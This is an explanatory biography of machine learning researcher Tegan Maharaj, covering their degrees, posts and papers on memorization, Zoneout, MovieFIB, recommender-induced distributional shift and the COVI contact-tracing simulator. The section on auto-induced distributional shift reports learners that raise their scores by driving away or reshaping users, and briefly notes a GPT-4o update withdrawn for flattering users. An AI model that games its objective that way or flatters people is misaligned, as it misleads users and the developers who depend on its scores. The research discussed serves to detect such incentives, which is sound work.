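# Tegan Maharaj: career and research in machine learning and responsible AI

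## Education, doctorate and academic posts

Tegan Maharaj is a machine learning researcher and an assistant professor in the Department of Decision Sciences at HEC Montréal, a business school affiliated with Université de Montréal. They are also a core academic member of Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute. In machine learning, a computer works out how to do a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer writes down. Much of Maharaj's research examines whether such systems still work outside the laboratory, on data unlike the data they learned from, and how to find that out before anyone relies on them. Maharaj finished a doctoral thesis at Polytechnique Montréal in 2022, taught at the University of Toronto, and returned to Montréal around the start of 2025.

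### Degrees and doctoral work

Maharaj earned a BSc in biology and computer science and then an MSc in computer science at Bishop's University, a small English-language university in Quebec, according to the HEC Montréal profile page *Tegan Maharaj*. Maharaj's later work also involves biology, including a Covid-19 simulator and projects on biodiversity.

In the acknowledgements of their doctoral thesis, *Generalizing in the Real World with Representation Learning* (2022), Maharaj recalled wanting to join Mila, then called Lisa, after reading *Representation Learning* by Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent. Bengio is one of the pioneers of deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Maharaj was then a master's student, and credits the decision to apply to several researchers who took the time to talk with them.

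Maharaj's doctorate, supervised by Christopher Pal, took about six years, which puts its start around 2016. Maharaj had full funding from NSERC, the Canadian federal agency for research in science and engineering, and IVADO, a Montréal consortium for research in data science and AI.

Maharaj earned a doctorate in computer engineering from Polytechnique, an engineering school affiliated with Université de Montréal. Pal, the supervisor, held a post at Polytechnique and did research at Mila, an institute that brings together professors and students from several universities but does not grant degrees. A Polytechnique student of Pal's could therefore spend the whole doctorate at Mila, alongside people registered elsewhere. Bengio, a professor at Université de Montréal, had set up the lab that grew into Mila. Maharaj thanks Bengio for that and for general mentorship, but Bengio was not the supervisor.

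Maharaj also helped run Mila as one of its first lab representatives, a group that included David Krueger, later a frequent co-author. They made what they call a small contribution to Theano, the lab's software for building neural networks, which automatically computed the derivatives needed for training. They remember, without much fondness, the spreadsheet the lab used to share its scarce graphics processors, which offered "many lessons in resource allocation and diplomacy".

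### The thesis and its theme

The thesis is dated May 2022. Michel Desmarais chaired the jury that accepted it. The jury also included Pal, as supervisor, Aishwarya Agrawal, and an external member, Margaret Mitchell, who is well known for research on AI ethics.

Maharaj describes the theme of the thesis as "real-world generalization with representation learning". In representation learning, a network learns which features of the data matter, whereas in earlier approaches engineers chose them by hand. The thesis brings together several papers on memorization in neural networks, a training technique for networks that process sequences, video understanding, recommendation systems and Covid-19 contact tracing. Maharaj describes their own contribution to each paper but warns that it "cannot be cleanly separated" from the work of their co-authors.

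An app that names the bird in a photograph illustrates the theme, and Maharaj uses the same example. Nobody has managed to write rules that identify a song sparrow from pixels, but many people can label photographs with the right names. These labelled photographs are the training data. A formula called the loss measures how far the model's guesses are from the labels. Training reduces the loss by adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the guesses mostly match.

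The app's users want it to correctly name photographs the model wasn't trained on, an ability called generalization. A perfect score on the training photographs is little evidence of this, because a model with enough parameters could simply store them. To measure generalization, developers usually split their collection at random into three sets. They train the model on the training set, use the validation set to follow progress and choose settings, and keep the test set unused until the end. If the app correctly names 98% of the training photographs and 85% of the test photographs, the generalization gap is 13 percentage points. A wide gap usually means the model has overfitted, or learned details of the training photographs that don't help with new ones.

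The 85% is a good forecast of how well the app will work for users only if some assumptions hold. The standard assumption is that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independence means that one photograph carries no information about which one comes next, so twenty frames of the same heron, shot in one burst, violate it. Identical distribution means that every photograph comes from the same source, with the same underlying mix of species, seasons and cameras. If both hold, the average loss on the sample (the empirical risk) should be close to the true risk, which is the average loss over everything the source could produce.

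Maharaj adds another condition, less often stated, and calls it the representativeness assumption. It requires the sample to resemble the data one cares about. Photographs taken at garden feeders in June could be fully i.i.d. and still not represent what a person would see walking along a beach in January.

That walker has run into distributional shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. If x is a photograph and y is the correct name, covariate shift is a change in the distribution of photographs, P(x), while the probability of each name given a photograph, P(y|x), stays the same. The photographs now show snow and a goldfinch that has lost its yellow, but the correct name is still goldfinch. In concept shift, P(y|x) itself changes. Ornithologists might decide that one species is really two, and a photograph that the app used to label correctly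 would then need a new name, even though the image is the same.

The random split hides all of this because the test photographs come from the same June pile as the training photographs, so the app can do well on its test and still fail on the beach. In the thesis, Maharaj complains that theorists often assume i.i.d. data, that real data rarely fit this assumption, and that researchers seldom examine the practical consequences. The thesis also covers shifts that occur when an AI system changes its own data, as a recommendation system can when it influences what its users look at next.

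Maharaj's thesis deals mostly with deep networks that learn from labelled examples and leaves out reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and causal methods, among others. Maharaj acknowledged these limits and a larger one, the omission of how people build AI systems, use them and are subject to them. Maharaj wrote that a purely technical approach to making such systems work in the real world "is doomed to failure". The thesis still focuses on the technical side because, Maharaj argued, concrete progress requires engaging with the methods that dominate the field.

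### Toronto, Cambridge and the Journal of Machine Learning Research

Maharaj wrote the final drafts of the thesis while an assistant professor in the University of Toronto's Faculty of Information, which covers librarianship, user interface design and data science. Maharaj also had ties to the Vector Institute, an independent non-profit centre for AI research in Toronto, and to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a University of Toronto network that studies the social effects of powerful technologies. The Schwartz Reisman Institute counts more than 180 researchers across 20 disciplines in *Our Community*.

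Maharaj probably started at the University of Toronto in 2021, though the university does not seem to have announced the appointment. In August 2025 Maharaj spoke at the forum of MUTEK, a Montréal digital arts festival. According to *Tegan Maharaj*, the speaker biography on MUTEK's site, they had "recently returned" to the city after four years as an assistant professor at Toronto. Maharaj was teaching in Montréal by the winter term of 2025, so four years at Toronto would put the start around January 2021. But Maharaj is missing from *The Faculty of Information has been hiring*, the Toronto faculty's list of recruits with start dates from July 2020 to January 2021. The list may be incomplete, so this is only weak evidence that Maharaj started slightly later and that the "four years" is rounded. The latest possible start is May 2022, when the thesis was done.

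Some biographies describe Maharaj as an affiliate of the Schwartz Reisman Institute. Others, including MUTEK's and *Tegan Maharaj*, a speaker page from the Canadian technology festival Elevate, use "fellow". The institute awards two-year faculty fellowships, but Maharaj is not among the four faculty fellows it named for 2023–25. Maharaj may have held a fellowship from another round, or the biographies may use the word loosely, so "affiliate" is the safer description.

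Maharaj was also a fellow of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a University of Cambridge group that studies threats to humanity's survival. According to CSER, Maharaj's work there examined the use of AI in forecasting and mitigating risk. The exact dates are uncertain, but the fellowship probably overlapped with Maharaj's job at Toronto, which CSER's undated profile lists as their employer. It had ended by August 2025, when MUTEK described Maharaj as an "alum fellow".

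Maharaj was also a longtime managing editor of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), one of the field's leading journals, which is free to both readers and authors. In *Message from outgoing co-EiC Bernhard Schölkopf* (2021), Schölkopf recounted that most of the editorial board of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned in 2001 after arguments with its publisher over subscription fees and closed access, and joined JMLR. Schölkopf, who was stepping down as co-editor-in-chief, also thanked Maharaj by name, so Maharaj was working for the journal by December 2021.

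Managing editors at JMLR help authors, reviewers and editors with the submission system throughout the review process, but do not decide which papers are accepted. *Retrospectives from 20 Years of JMLR* (Pedregosa, Maharaj and colleagues, 2022) describes that process. An editor-in-chief scans each submission and, if it is in scope, passes it to an action editor, a senior researcher who finds two or three reviewers and makes the decision. There were two managing editors at the time, and successive managing editors had maintained the system's software since 2003. Everyone except a part-time editorial assistant worked unpaid.

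The journal was busy at the time. It published 290 papers in 2021, compared with 10 in 2002, and the average action editor handled 11.7 submissions in 2020, up from 4.5 ten years earlier. The median wait for a first round of reviews had reached 187 days. Pedregosa and colleagues also estimated, by guessing gender from first names, that women made up 17% of action editors in 2021, up from under 10% in 2013 to 2016, but they considered this still far from balanced.

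Maharaj's editorship appears to be over. MUTEK still gave the title in August 2025, but JMLR's *Editorial Board* now names four other managing editors.

### The return to Montréal

HEC Montréal does not seem to have announced Maharaj's appointment either, but its date is easier to estimate. HEC lists Maharaj as teaching Trustworthy Machine Learning in Winter 2025, a term that begins in January. An earlier version of the HEC profile lists only that course and has "Forthcoming" in the research section, as might be expected for a new arrival. By 26 April 2025, the organisers of a Singapore conference on AI were listing Maharaj's HEC and Mila posts in SCAI's *Tegan MAHARAJ* (2025). Maharaj therefore most likely moved to HEC in late 2024 or at the very start of 2025. A second course, Responsible AI, followed in Winter 2026.

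Several undated biographies, including those from CSER and Elevate, still place Maharaj at Toronto. They are out of date.

Maharaj's Mila membership works much as it did in Maharaj's student days, but now as a professor employed by HEC. Mila uses the title "core academic member" for professors who hold a university post and do research and supervise students as part of the institute. MUTEK's phrase "core professor at Mila" refers to the same role. Mila's directory entry, *Tegan Maharaj*, lists three master's students, two registered at HEC and one at Université de Montréal. Mila also has a separate entry for Maharaj under "Alumni", presumably left over from the doctorate.

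In the main entry, Maharaj describes two strands of recent research: using deep networks to analyse policies and reduce risks, and designing data sets and small artificial environments that show how a system learns or how it might behave once people start using it. Both reflect a general interest in "what goes into" a deep model, which for Maharaj covers the training data, how developers define the task, and the norms and incentives of the society that will use it.

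## Early research on how neural networks learn

Three of the collaborative papers in Maharaj's thesis were published in 2016 and 2017. One studied why large neural networks generalize at all, one introduced a method to improve generalization in networks that process sequences, and one presented a test of how well models understand video. The field has since moved to other designs and far larger models, so most of the scores below are of historical interest.

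### Memorization in image classifiers

Neural networks often generalize very well even when they have more parameters than training examples. According to the textbook account, such networks should memorize the examples one by one and do badly on anything new. They are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters a little at a time, using a small random batch of examples for each adjustment. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that networks trained this way can fit pure noise, and that this doesn't take much longer than fitting real data. An inability to memorize therefore couldn't explain why the networks generalize well, and they might also be memorizing real photographs.

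Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested this suspicion in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They defined memorization informally as whatever a network does when it trains on noise, which has no real patterns to find. They could then train the same network on real data and look for differences. A difference shows that the network isn't treating real data as it treats noise, but it can't rule out some memorization of real data.

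The experiments used two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories). The group created noise either by replacing images with random static or by keeping the images and assigning them random labels, so that a frog might be labelled "truck". In the thesis, Maharaj sorts the results into five differences.

Arpit and colleagues found that a network with 4,096 units in each of its two layers did about as well as it could on clean MNIST, but when they mixed noise into the training set, larger networks did better on the validation set. This is odd because textbooks recommend a smaller network, which has no room for the noise. They guessed that a larger network can store the noisy examples without disturbing what it has learned from the clean ones. They saw no such relationship between size and performance for random labels on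 CIFAR-10.

As the training set grew, the difficulty of fitting noise also rose faster than the difficulty of fitting real data. A network that has seen thousands of handwritten sevens learns little from another one, but it must memorize each new image of random pixels.

The third difference is that real data contain both easy and hard examples. The group trained a network 100 times, each time for one epoch (a single pass through the data) from a different random starting point, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. It got some real digits right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With static, the error counts varied about as much as chance would produce if every example were equally hard.

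For the fourth comparison, the group measured how complicated a network's learned rule is. They called an image critical if changing each pixel by no more than a small amount could change the label the network gives it. The critical sample ratio is the share of examined images that are critical. A high ratio means that many images lie close to a boundary between categories, which suggests a complicated rule. For CIFAR-10, the largest change allowed per pixel was 0.3 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, far too small for a person to notice. The search can miss some critical images, so the measured ratio is a lower bound.

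The critical sample ratio rose during training for all the data sets, but for real data it levelled off at about half the value for noise. In the most informative runs, 20% to 80% of the training images had random labels. Accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell while the ratio climbed steeply. The network had apparently learned the simple shared patterns first and memorized the wrong labels afterwards.

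The last difference involves regularization. Dropout, a widely used form of it, sets a random selection of a network's units to zero at each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. With a suitable amount of dropout, networks became much worse at fitting random labels but hardly any worse at classifying real images they hadn't seen. Dropout achieved this better than the other methods the group compared.

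Maharaj is seventh of eleven authors and not among the four who share lead credit, but the thesis describes a substantial role. Maharaj worked with David Krueger on the initial framing, including the definition of memorization as behaviour on random data. Maharaj also suggested the experiment on data set size, ran and plotted the experiments on critical samples, and wrote significant portions of the text.

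According to the thesis, the study was also limited because it covered only images and because random static is a poor stand-in for the noise in real data. More fundamentally, the experiments show that networks find patterns before they memorize but don't explain why, as Arpit and colleagues acknowledged.

### Simple patterns in large language models

Large language models also seem to learn simple things first, although they are very different from a small image classifier. They learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in huge amounts of text. According to a review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a language model early in training mostly captures low-order statistics, such as how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which, and it learns more complex structure later.

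In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied the order in which language models learn skills. They tested models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 small tasks, using copies saved at intervals during training, and recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. Copying a word came first, and multistep arithmetic came late. Tasks that combine two skills, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", mostly emerged after the separate skills. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orders. This agreement did not hold when the group instead timed each skill by the model's progress towards its own best score.

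It is also unclear why models learn in this order. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write that researchers studying the preference for simple patterns are still gathering what they would need to explain it. Liu and colleagues complain that researchers often don't define "simplicity" precisely. The critical sample ratio is at least precisely defined, but it applies to the rule a classifier has learned and doesn't measure how simple a task is.

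Learning simple patterns first is not always an advantage. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) treats it as a weakness to correct, because a model can rely on the easiest clue in a sentence and neglect others. Repeating difficult examples in the training data made the learning more even and lowered the loss on validation text.

The 2017 finding has therefore held up fairly well as a description of the order in which networks learn. However, the newer studies mostly compare simple patterns with complex ones, so they provide less evidence about the other part of the finding, that networks learn patterns before they memorize.

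### Recurrent networks and Zoneout

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence, such as the letters of a sentence, one element at a time. Its only memory of what it has read is a list of numbers called the hidden state. At each step, it computes a new hidden state from the previous one and the new input, using the same parameters every time.

Maharaj coded and ran the first memorization experiments on recurrent networks. The group moved them out of the main paper for lack of space, and they became *Memorization in Recurrent Neural Networks*, a 2017 workshop paper by Maharaj, Krueger and Tim Cooijmans, which the thesis reproduces. The networks either read handwritten digits pixel by pixel or predicted the next character in the Penn Treebank, a standard English text dataset of about a million words.

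Here, unlike in the image study, the networks failed to fit noise versions of the full Penn Treebank or of an eighth of it, and partly succeeded only with about one sixty-fourth or less. The paper is inconsistent about which kind of noise is harder, giving random labels in its list of findings but random inputs in a figure caption. Another difference from the image study was that some examples were consistently easier than others even among sequences of pure noise.

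Maharaj and two co-authors suggested that recurrent networks might rely more on patterns and so generalize better. The evidence is thin because recurrent networks are hard to train, and on these tasks they don't usually get close to 100% training accuracy even with real data. Their failure on noise could just be due to the training method. The three researchers presented the paper as work in progress and planned tests with artificial sequences to tell these explanations apart.

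Recurrent networks can overfit real data, especially small data sets. Dropout, the obvious remedy, works badly on the connections that carry memory from step to step. If dropout resets a unit with probability 0.5 at every step, the unit has about a one in a thousand chance of keeping its contents for ten steps. In *Zoneout*, Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues (2016) proposed a small change to dropout that still picks units at random during training, but makes them keep their previous values instead of setting them to zero.

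In symbols, let hₜ₋₁ be a unit's old value and h̃ₜ the value the network would normally give it next. A random mask dₜ is 1 with probability z, meaning "keep the old value", and 0 otherwise. The update is

hₜ = dₜ × hₜ₋₁ + (1 − dₜ) × h̃ₜ

whereas dropout with the same mask would give hₜ = (1 − dₜ) × h̃ₜ. (One of the published equations uses the mask the other way round.) A single step with four units and made-up values looks like this:

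| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old value | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Proposed value | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.7 |
| Mask | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Result with zoneout | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Result with dropout | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

After training, the randomness stops and each unit takes the average of the two outcomes, weighted by z. With z = 0.5, unit 1 would get 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

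Keeping old values also helps with the vanishing gradient, an old problem in recurrent networks. For a network to learn that an early letter matters to a late prediction, a correction signal called the gradient has to pass back through every step in between. Each step multiplies the signal by some factor. If that factor is 0.9, less than one part in 30,000 is left after 100 steps. When a unit keeps its old value, the factor along the connection to its previous step is exactly 1. In a test on digits read pixel by pixel in scrambled order, more of the signal reached the early steps with zoneout than with dropout or no regularization.

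The main experiments used the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with a separate memory cell that stores information for longer. The best setting kept each cell's value with probability 0.5 and each hidden unit's value with probability 0.05. The group measured predictions on the Penn Treebank in bits per character, where lower is better and a score of 1 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct next characters is one half.

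Krueger and colleagues give 1.27 bits per character for their best LSTM in the text of their paper, but their results table lists 1.252 on the test set. The same network scored 1.356 without regularization and 1.286 with a version of dropout adapted to recurrent networks. Zoneout also improved the results of two simpler designs, from 1.53 to 1.41 for gated recurrent units (GRUs) and from 1.67 to 1.52 for basic "tanh" networks.

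Maharaj's thesis calls the results on the Penn Treebank and Wikipedia text state of the art, but the published table lists better scores for both from a competing three-layer model, which may have appeared after the experiments. The group did set a record low error rate of 4.1% on the scrambled digits by combining zoneout with another technique.

A reviewer asked whether the benefit came from the randomness or from the extra connections to the past. To test this, Maharaj fixed one random mask at the start and used it for every example. The network did worse than one with no regularization, so the benefit depended on the randomness.

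Krueger and Maharaj are joint first authors. Anirudh Goyal had proposed the random connections in discussion with Krueger, who wrote the initial code. Maharaj rewrote the initial experiments with János Kramár, took over managing the project, ran the best Penn Treebank experiments and wrote most of the experimental sections.

In practice, zoneout is limited to recurrent networks. On ordinary layered networks, a version of it did worse than dropout and other existing methods. That limit matters more now than in 2016 because large language models generally use the transformer, a design without recurrence. Maharaj's thesis leaves trying something like zoneout on transformers to future work.

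### MovieFIB

The third project was about measuring how well models describe video clips. The models were doing poorly, and Maharaj suspected that the scoring was part of the problem. The usual scores, such as BLEU, count how many words a model's caption shares with a caption written by a person. If the person wrote "She shakes her head", the caption "The woman refuses" conveys the meaning but shares no words with the reference, while "She nods her head" shares three of its four words but means the opposite.

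Maharaj proposed hiding one word in a sentence about a video clip, such as "She ___ her head", and having the model fill it in. The rest of the sentence establishes what the question is about and how to phrase the answer, so there are far fewer acceptable responses than for a free caption. An answer is correct only if it matches the missing word, and the score is the percentage of correct answers.

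In *A dataset and exploration of models for understanding video data* (2016), Maharaj, Ballas and colleagues used this idea to build MovieFIB ("FIB" stands for "fill in the blank"). The sentences came from the narration that film companies record for blind and visually impaired audiences, matched to clips about four seconds long. A program labelled the parts of speech and blanked out nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, skipping words that were on a stoplist or occurred fewer than 50 times in the training set. This produced 348,998 questions without anyone having to write them. The test questions came from films that weren't in the training set.

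The models combined recurrent networks that processed the sentence from both ends towards the blank with another recurrent network that processed features of the video frames. The team also asked crowd workers 569 of the test questions, with and without the clip.

| Who answered | Sentence only | Sentence and video |
|---|---|---|
| Best model by Maharaj and colleagues | 35.0% | 36.3% |
| People | 30.2% | 68.7% |

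Seeing the clip more than doubled people's accuracy but raised the model's by only 1.3 points, to 36.3%, so the model was mostly guessing words from the text. It even scored higher than people who saw only the sentence, probably because it had trained on about 100,000 of these narrations and learned their style. A related model came close to its best score with only two frames from each clip, which also suggests the models made little use of movement. By the time of the paper, an outside group had reached 38.0% with a single model, still far below people who saw the clip.

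To check that accuracy was a sensible measure, Maharaj and colleagues had crowd workers judge the models' answers, and the judgments tracked accuracy well. The workers also judged the official answers, rating about 80% perfect but saying that 3% made no sense. One of these was "eyes" as the answer to "He ___ her", a use of the verb that some workers may not have known.

Maharaj was first author of the MovieFIB paper, with Pal among the co-authors, and ran the fill-in-the-blank track of a public competition on film description for two years. In the thesis, Maharaj points out that the task resembles masked language modelling, in which a model learns by filling in hidden words. Google's language model BERT made that method famous soon after MovieFIB. Earlier researchers had already used blanks to test video models, but with multiple-choice answers. MovieFIB avoided that format because the difficulty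 then depends heavily on the wrong options.

MovieFIB required models to choose from a fixed vocabulary, a limit the thesis acknowledges. Later language models avoid it by building words out of smaller pieces. A blank can also have more than one good answer. *FIBER* (2021), which introduced a later data set, argues that accepting only the original word would mark "child" wrong where the narrator had said "kid". It used paid crowd workers to supply other valid answers, which gave up some of the convenience of generating the questions automatically.

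## Testing AI systems before they are used

The scores for zoneout and MovieFIB came from fixed test sets, which stay the same however a model answers. Once people use a system, its answers can change what they do next, and so change the data it receives. In the thesis, Maharaj proposes two methods for showing this effect, which fixed test sets can't capture. A unit test is a tiny artificial environment that checks a learning algorithm for one behaviour. A sandbox is a detailed simulation in which developers can train a system and watch it run before anyone relies on it. The unit tests came from a project on recommendation systems, and the sandbox from work on a Covid-19 app.

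### Recommenders that change their users

Suppose a news site judges its recommender by how often it correctly predicts which article a reader will click. Fifty of the site's 100 readers nearly always click on football, and the recommender is right about them 90% of the time. The other fifty have varied tastes, and it is right about them half the time, so its overall accuracy is 70%. If 25 of the readers with varied tastes get bored and leave, accuracy rises to about 77%. If all fifty leave, it reaches 90%, although the recommender is no better at predicting what the remaining readers will click. The recommender can also raise its accuracy by changing the tastes of readers who stay. If it keeps showing everyone football and some of them come to like it, their clicks become easier to predict.

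Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this effect auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. ADS is a change in the data that the algorithm itself causes. The bird app's failure on the winter beach isn't an example of ADS, because the app didn't cause the change in its data.

Auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) can be harmless or even intended. For example, a collision alarm that works well prevents the crashes it predicts. But ADS could be harmful if a hospital relied on a medical model that predicted a low risk from pneumonia for asthma patients. Their risk was low because doctors had treated them more aggressively, so treating them less because of the prediction would put them in danger.

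The news site's operators want good predictions about the readers they already have, but driving readers away can raise the site's accuracy score just as much. Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present whenever some behaviour would raise the score, and hidden if the learning algorithm wouldn't learn that behaviour even with unlimited training. One way to hide the incentive for ADS is to make the algorithm myopic, so that it optimizes only the score at the current step. This works because changing the readers raises the score only at later steps. Developers may not know they are relying on this, so they could switch to another training method without changing how the score is calculated, and get very different behaviour.

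### A game against one's past self

The main unit test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle from game theory in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off cooperating. Here a single learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward at each step depends on what it does now and what it did last time:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
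| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

In both rows, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating, but it moves the learner to the upper row, which lowers the next reward by 1. A learner that always defects earns −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates earns 0.

The designers set the learner to maximize only its current reward, so it should defect every time. It fails the test if it cooperates, even though cooperation earns more in the long run. Cooperating shows that the training process can favour a lower reward now in exchange for a better situation later. A recommender trained the same way might make fewer correct predictions today and end up with readers who are easier to predict.

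Another test does the same for prediction. The learner has to guess two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess for both is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other exactly zero at the next step. That guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces the error later.

Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. The group then added population-based training, which developers use to tune settings such as the size of each parameter adjustment. This method trains many learners at once. At regular intervals, it ranks them by their latest score, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies the settings. With large populations, learners trained this way often failed the tests, even though each one still optimized only its current reward.

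This may be because, under the reward table, a learner that keeps defecting earns 1/2 at most once and −1/2 from then on, while a steady cooperator earns 0. The cooperator therefore usually ranks higher, and copying spreads its behaviour. Larger populations and more frequent copying made failure more common.

Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, can fail as well as population-based training. It ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs without a population, but only after the group gave it an artificial memory of an earlier move and a favourable starting position. Without them, it always learned to defect.

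As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to the next learner to arrive, so cooperating no longer improves a learner's own ranking. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in a population of 10 with copying at every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

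### The simulated news site

The group also built a small simulated news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the reader clicks on something. Readers of that type then become more or less likely to visit, depending on how much the top article interests them. Their interest in that article's topic always grows, an assumption based on research showing that people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before.

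The recommender became accurate sooner with population-based training, but the mix of readers and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of reader left. Faster learning might explain part of the difference, so the group also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Population-based training was associated with larger changes in the readers above 60% accuracy, but smaller ones at low accuracy.

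Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the drift, probably because the copies of the site develop different readerships. The best recommendation in one copy may then be wrong in the next. This problem doesn't arise in the prisoner's dilemma because every copy follows the same simple rules.

The experiment is good evidence that changing the training method can speed up drift, but weak evidence about real news sites, because the group programmed the simulated readers to change. The results also held up only if the site started with a fairly even mix of readers and this mix changed faster than the readers' interests. Maharaj acknowledges that the environment is minimal and that a larger or real-world experiment would make a better case for the unit tests.

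In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The episode resembles ADS in that the system scored better in a way its developers didn't want, but it is not a clear case, because flattery can win approval without changing anyone's tastes.

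Krueger is first author of the 2020 paper. Maharaj joined the early discussions about keeping learners myopic, helped coin the term ADS, and had the idea of treating the environments as unit tests. Maharaj also suggested the news site experiments, helped code and run them, and wrote most of the text about them.

### COVI and proactive contact tracing

Maharaj was using agent-based models to produce training data about ecosystems when Bengio asked the lab for help with a Covid-19 app, later named COVI. The thesis dates this to "early 2021", which must be a mistake, presumably for early 2020, because Bengio published a post on tracing the disease with AI on 23 March 2020 and the project's two main research papers appeared that October.

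Most tracing apps at the time used a method that *Predicting Infectiousness for Proactive Contact Tracing* (Bengio, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) calls binary contact tracing. When a user tests positive, the app tells all of that person's recent contacts to quarantine. The warning often comes too late, because people tend to be most infectious before they have symptoms or a test result. The method also sends many healthy people into quarantine.

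The proactive method can warn people earlier because it uses weaker clues, such as symptoms. Suppose Ana and Ben have lunch together on Monday, and Ana reports a fever on Wednesday. Her phone raises its estimate of how infectious she was on Monday and sends Ben's phone an updated risk level. Ben's phone combines this with his age, health conditions, symptoms and other encounters, and may advise him to see fewer people for a while. Binary tracing would not alert Ben until Ana tested positive.

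A neural network needs examples with known answers to learn to estimate how infectious people are, but nobody can measure this for thousands of people each day. The team therefore built COVI-AgentSim, a simulation in which each simulated person's infectiousness is known and no real person gives up private data.

### Inside the simulator

COVI-AgentSim is an agent-based model, meaning that it represents each person separately and lets them interact. Gupta, Maharaj and colleagues (2020), in *COVI-AgentSim*, gave every simulated person an age, a sex, a home, possibly a workplace and a set of medical conditions. These people move between homes, schools, workplaces and other places. An infection can occur when an infectious person spends at least 15 minutes within two metres of someone susceptible. Its probability is

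P = 1 − e^(−λ)

where λ increases with the infected person's viral load, the length of the meeting and the other person's susceptibility, and also depends on the place. If λ is 0.1, for example, the chance of infection is about 9.5%, and if λ doubles, the chance rises to about 18%.

The simulator also includes many things that make tracing difficult. Colds and flu cause misleading symptoms, some users don't report their symptoms or report ones they don't have, and people sometimes ignore the app's advice. Tests are in short supply, and they miss 67% of cases four days after infection.

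The team set the simulator up to resemble Montréal. With 30,000 simulated people, the shares who were in hospital or died roughly followed the real figures from the first wave. Other statistics fit less well. About 56% of transmission in the simulator occurred before symptoms, compared with 44% in published research, and recovery took about 19 days instead of 14. But for comparing apps, the ranking of the methods matters more than exact case numbers, and that ranking stayed much the same when Gupta and colleagues varied the share of people without symptoms from 0 to 100% and the share infected at the start from 0.1% to 12.8%.

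### Training the predictor, and retraining it

To train the predictor, Bengio and colleagues ran the simulator 240 times and collected about ten million examples. Each example pairs the data one person's phone would have with that person's true infectiousness on each day over about the past two weeks. The runs differed in app adoption, social distancing and how often people ignored advice, so that the network wouldn't depend on a single version of the epidemic. Training reduced the squared difference between the predicted and true values.

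Before a predictor existed, the first training runs needed another basis for the app's advice. The simulator could supply true infectiousness values, but advice based on them is unrealistically good and might even end the outbreak early. A real predictor makes mistakes, so it would face epidemics unlike those in its training data. Its risk messages also become inputs to the predictors on other phones. This is another case of ADS, and it occurs even if the predictor works exactly as intended, because preventing infections changes who gets infected and when.

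The team started by adding random errors to the true values, to imitate an imperfect predictor. They trained a network on the resulting data, used it to generate the advice, collected new data and trained it further. They called this iterative retraining and settled on three rounds. Of the two types of network they tested, Deep Sets improved in every round, but the Set Transformer stopped improving after the second, perhaps because it had begun to overfit. In the thesis, Maharaj notes that the method uses a lot of data and would prefer one that adapts as the shift happens.

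### Infections against mobility

Any method can reduce infections by keeping everyone at home, so a fair comparison has to hold the average number of daily contacts equal. The team measured spread by the reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects. Small differences in R compound quickly. If R stays at 1.2, 100 cases lead to about 620 in the tenth round of infection, whereas at 0.9 they lead to about 35.

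With 60% of the population using the app, binary tracing had a 12% advantage in R over no tracing, measured near R = 1. The advantage was 25% with the Set Transformer and 31% with Deep Sets. Far fewer healthy people were also told to quarantine with either network than with binary tracing. In the simulator paper, a simpler method with handwritten rules had a 17.4% advantage, compared with 10.7% for binary tracing, so much of the networks' improvement came from what they learned and not just from the extra clues.

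These figures probably overstate the networks' performance. The networks were both trained and tested in COVI-AgentSim, so they could exploit any mistakes in how it models symptoms or viral load. Binary tracing learned nothing from the simulator, so it didn't have this advantage. Varying the settings between runs reduces the problem but doesn't change the underlying disease model.

Adoption is the other weak point. A phone can record a meeting only if both people have the app, so the share of contacts recorded is roughly the square of the share of people using it. At 60% adoption this is 36%, and at 30% it is 9%. At 30% adoption, the networks still did better than binary tracing, but all the methods had less effect. Maharaj gives this sensitivity to adoption as a reason simulations aren't enough, and calls the work an initial study that a randomized trial should follow.

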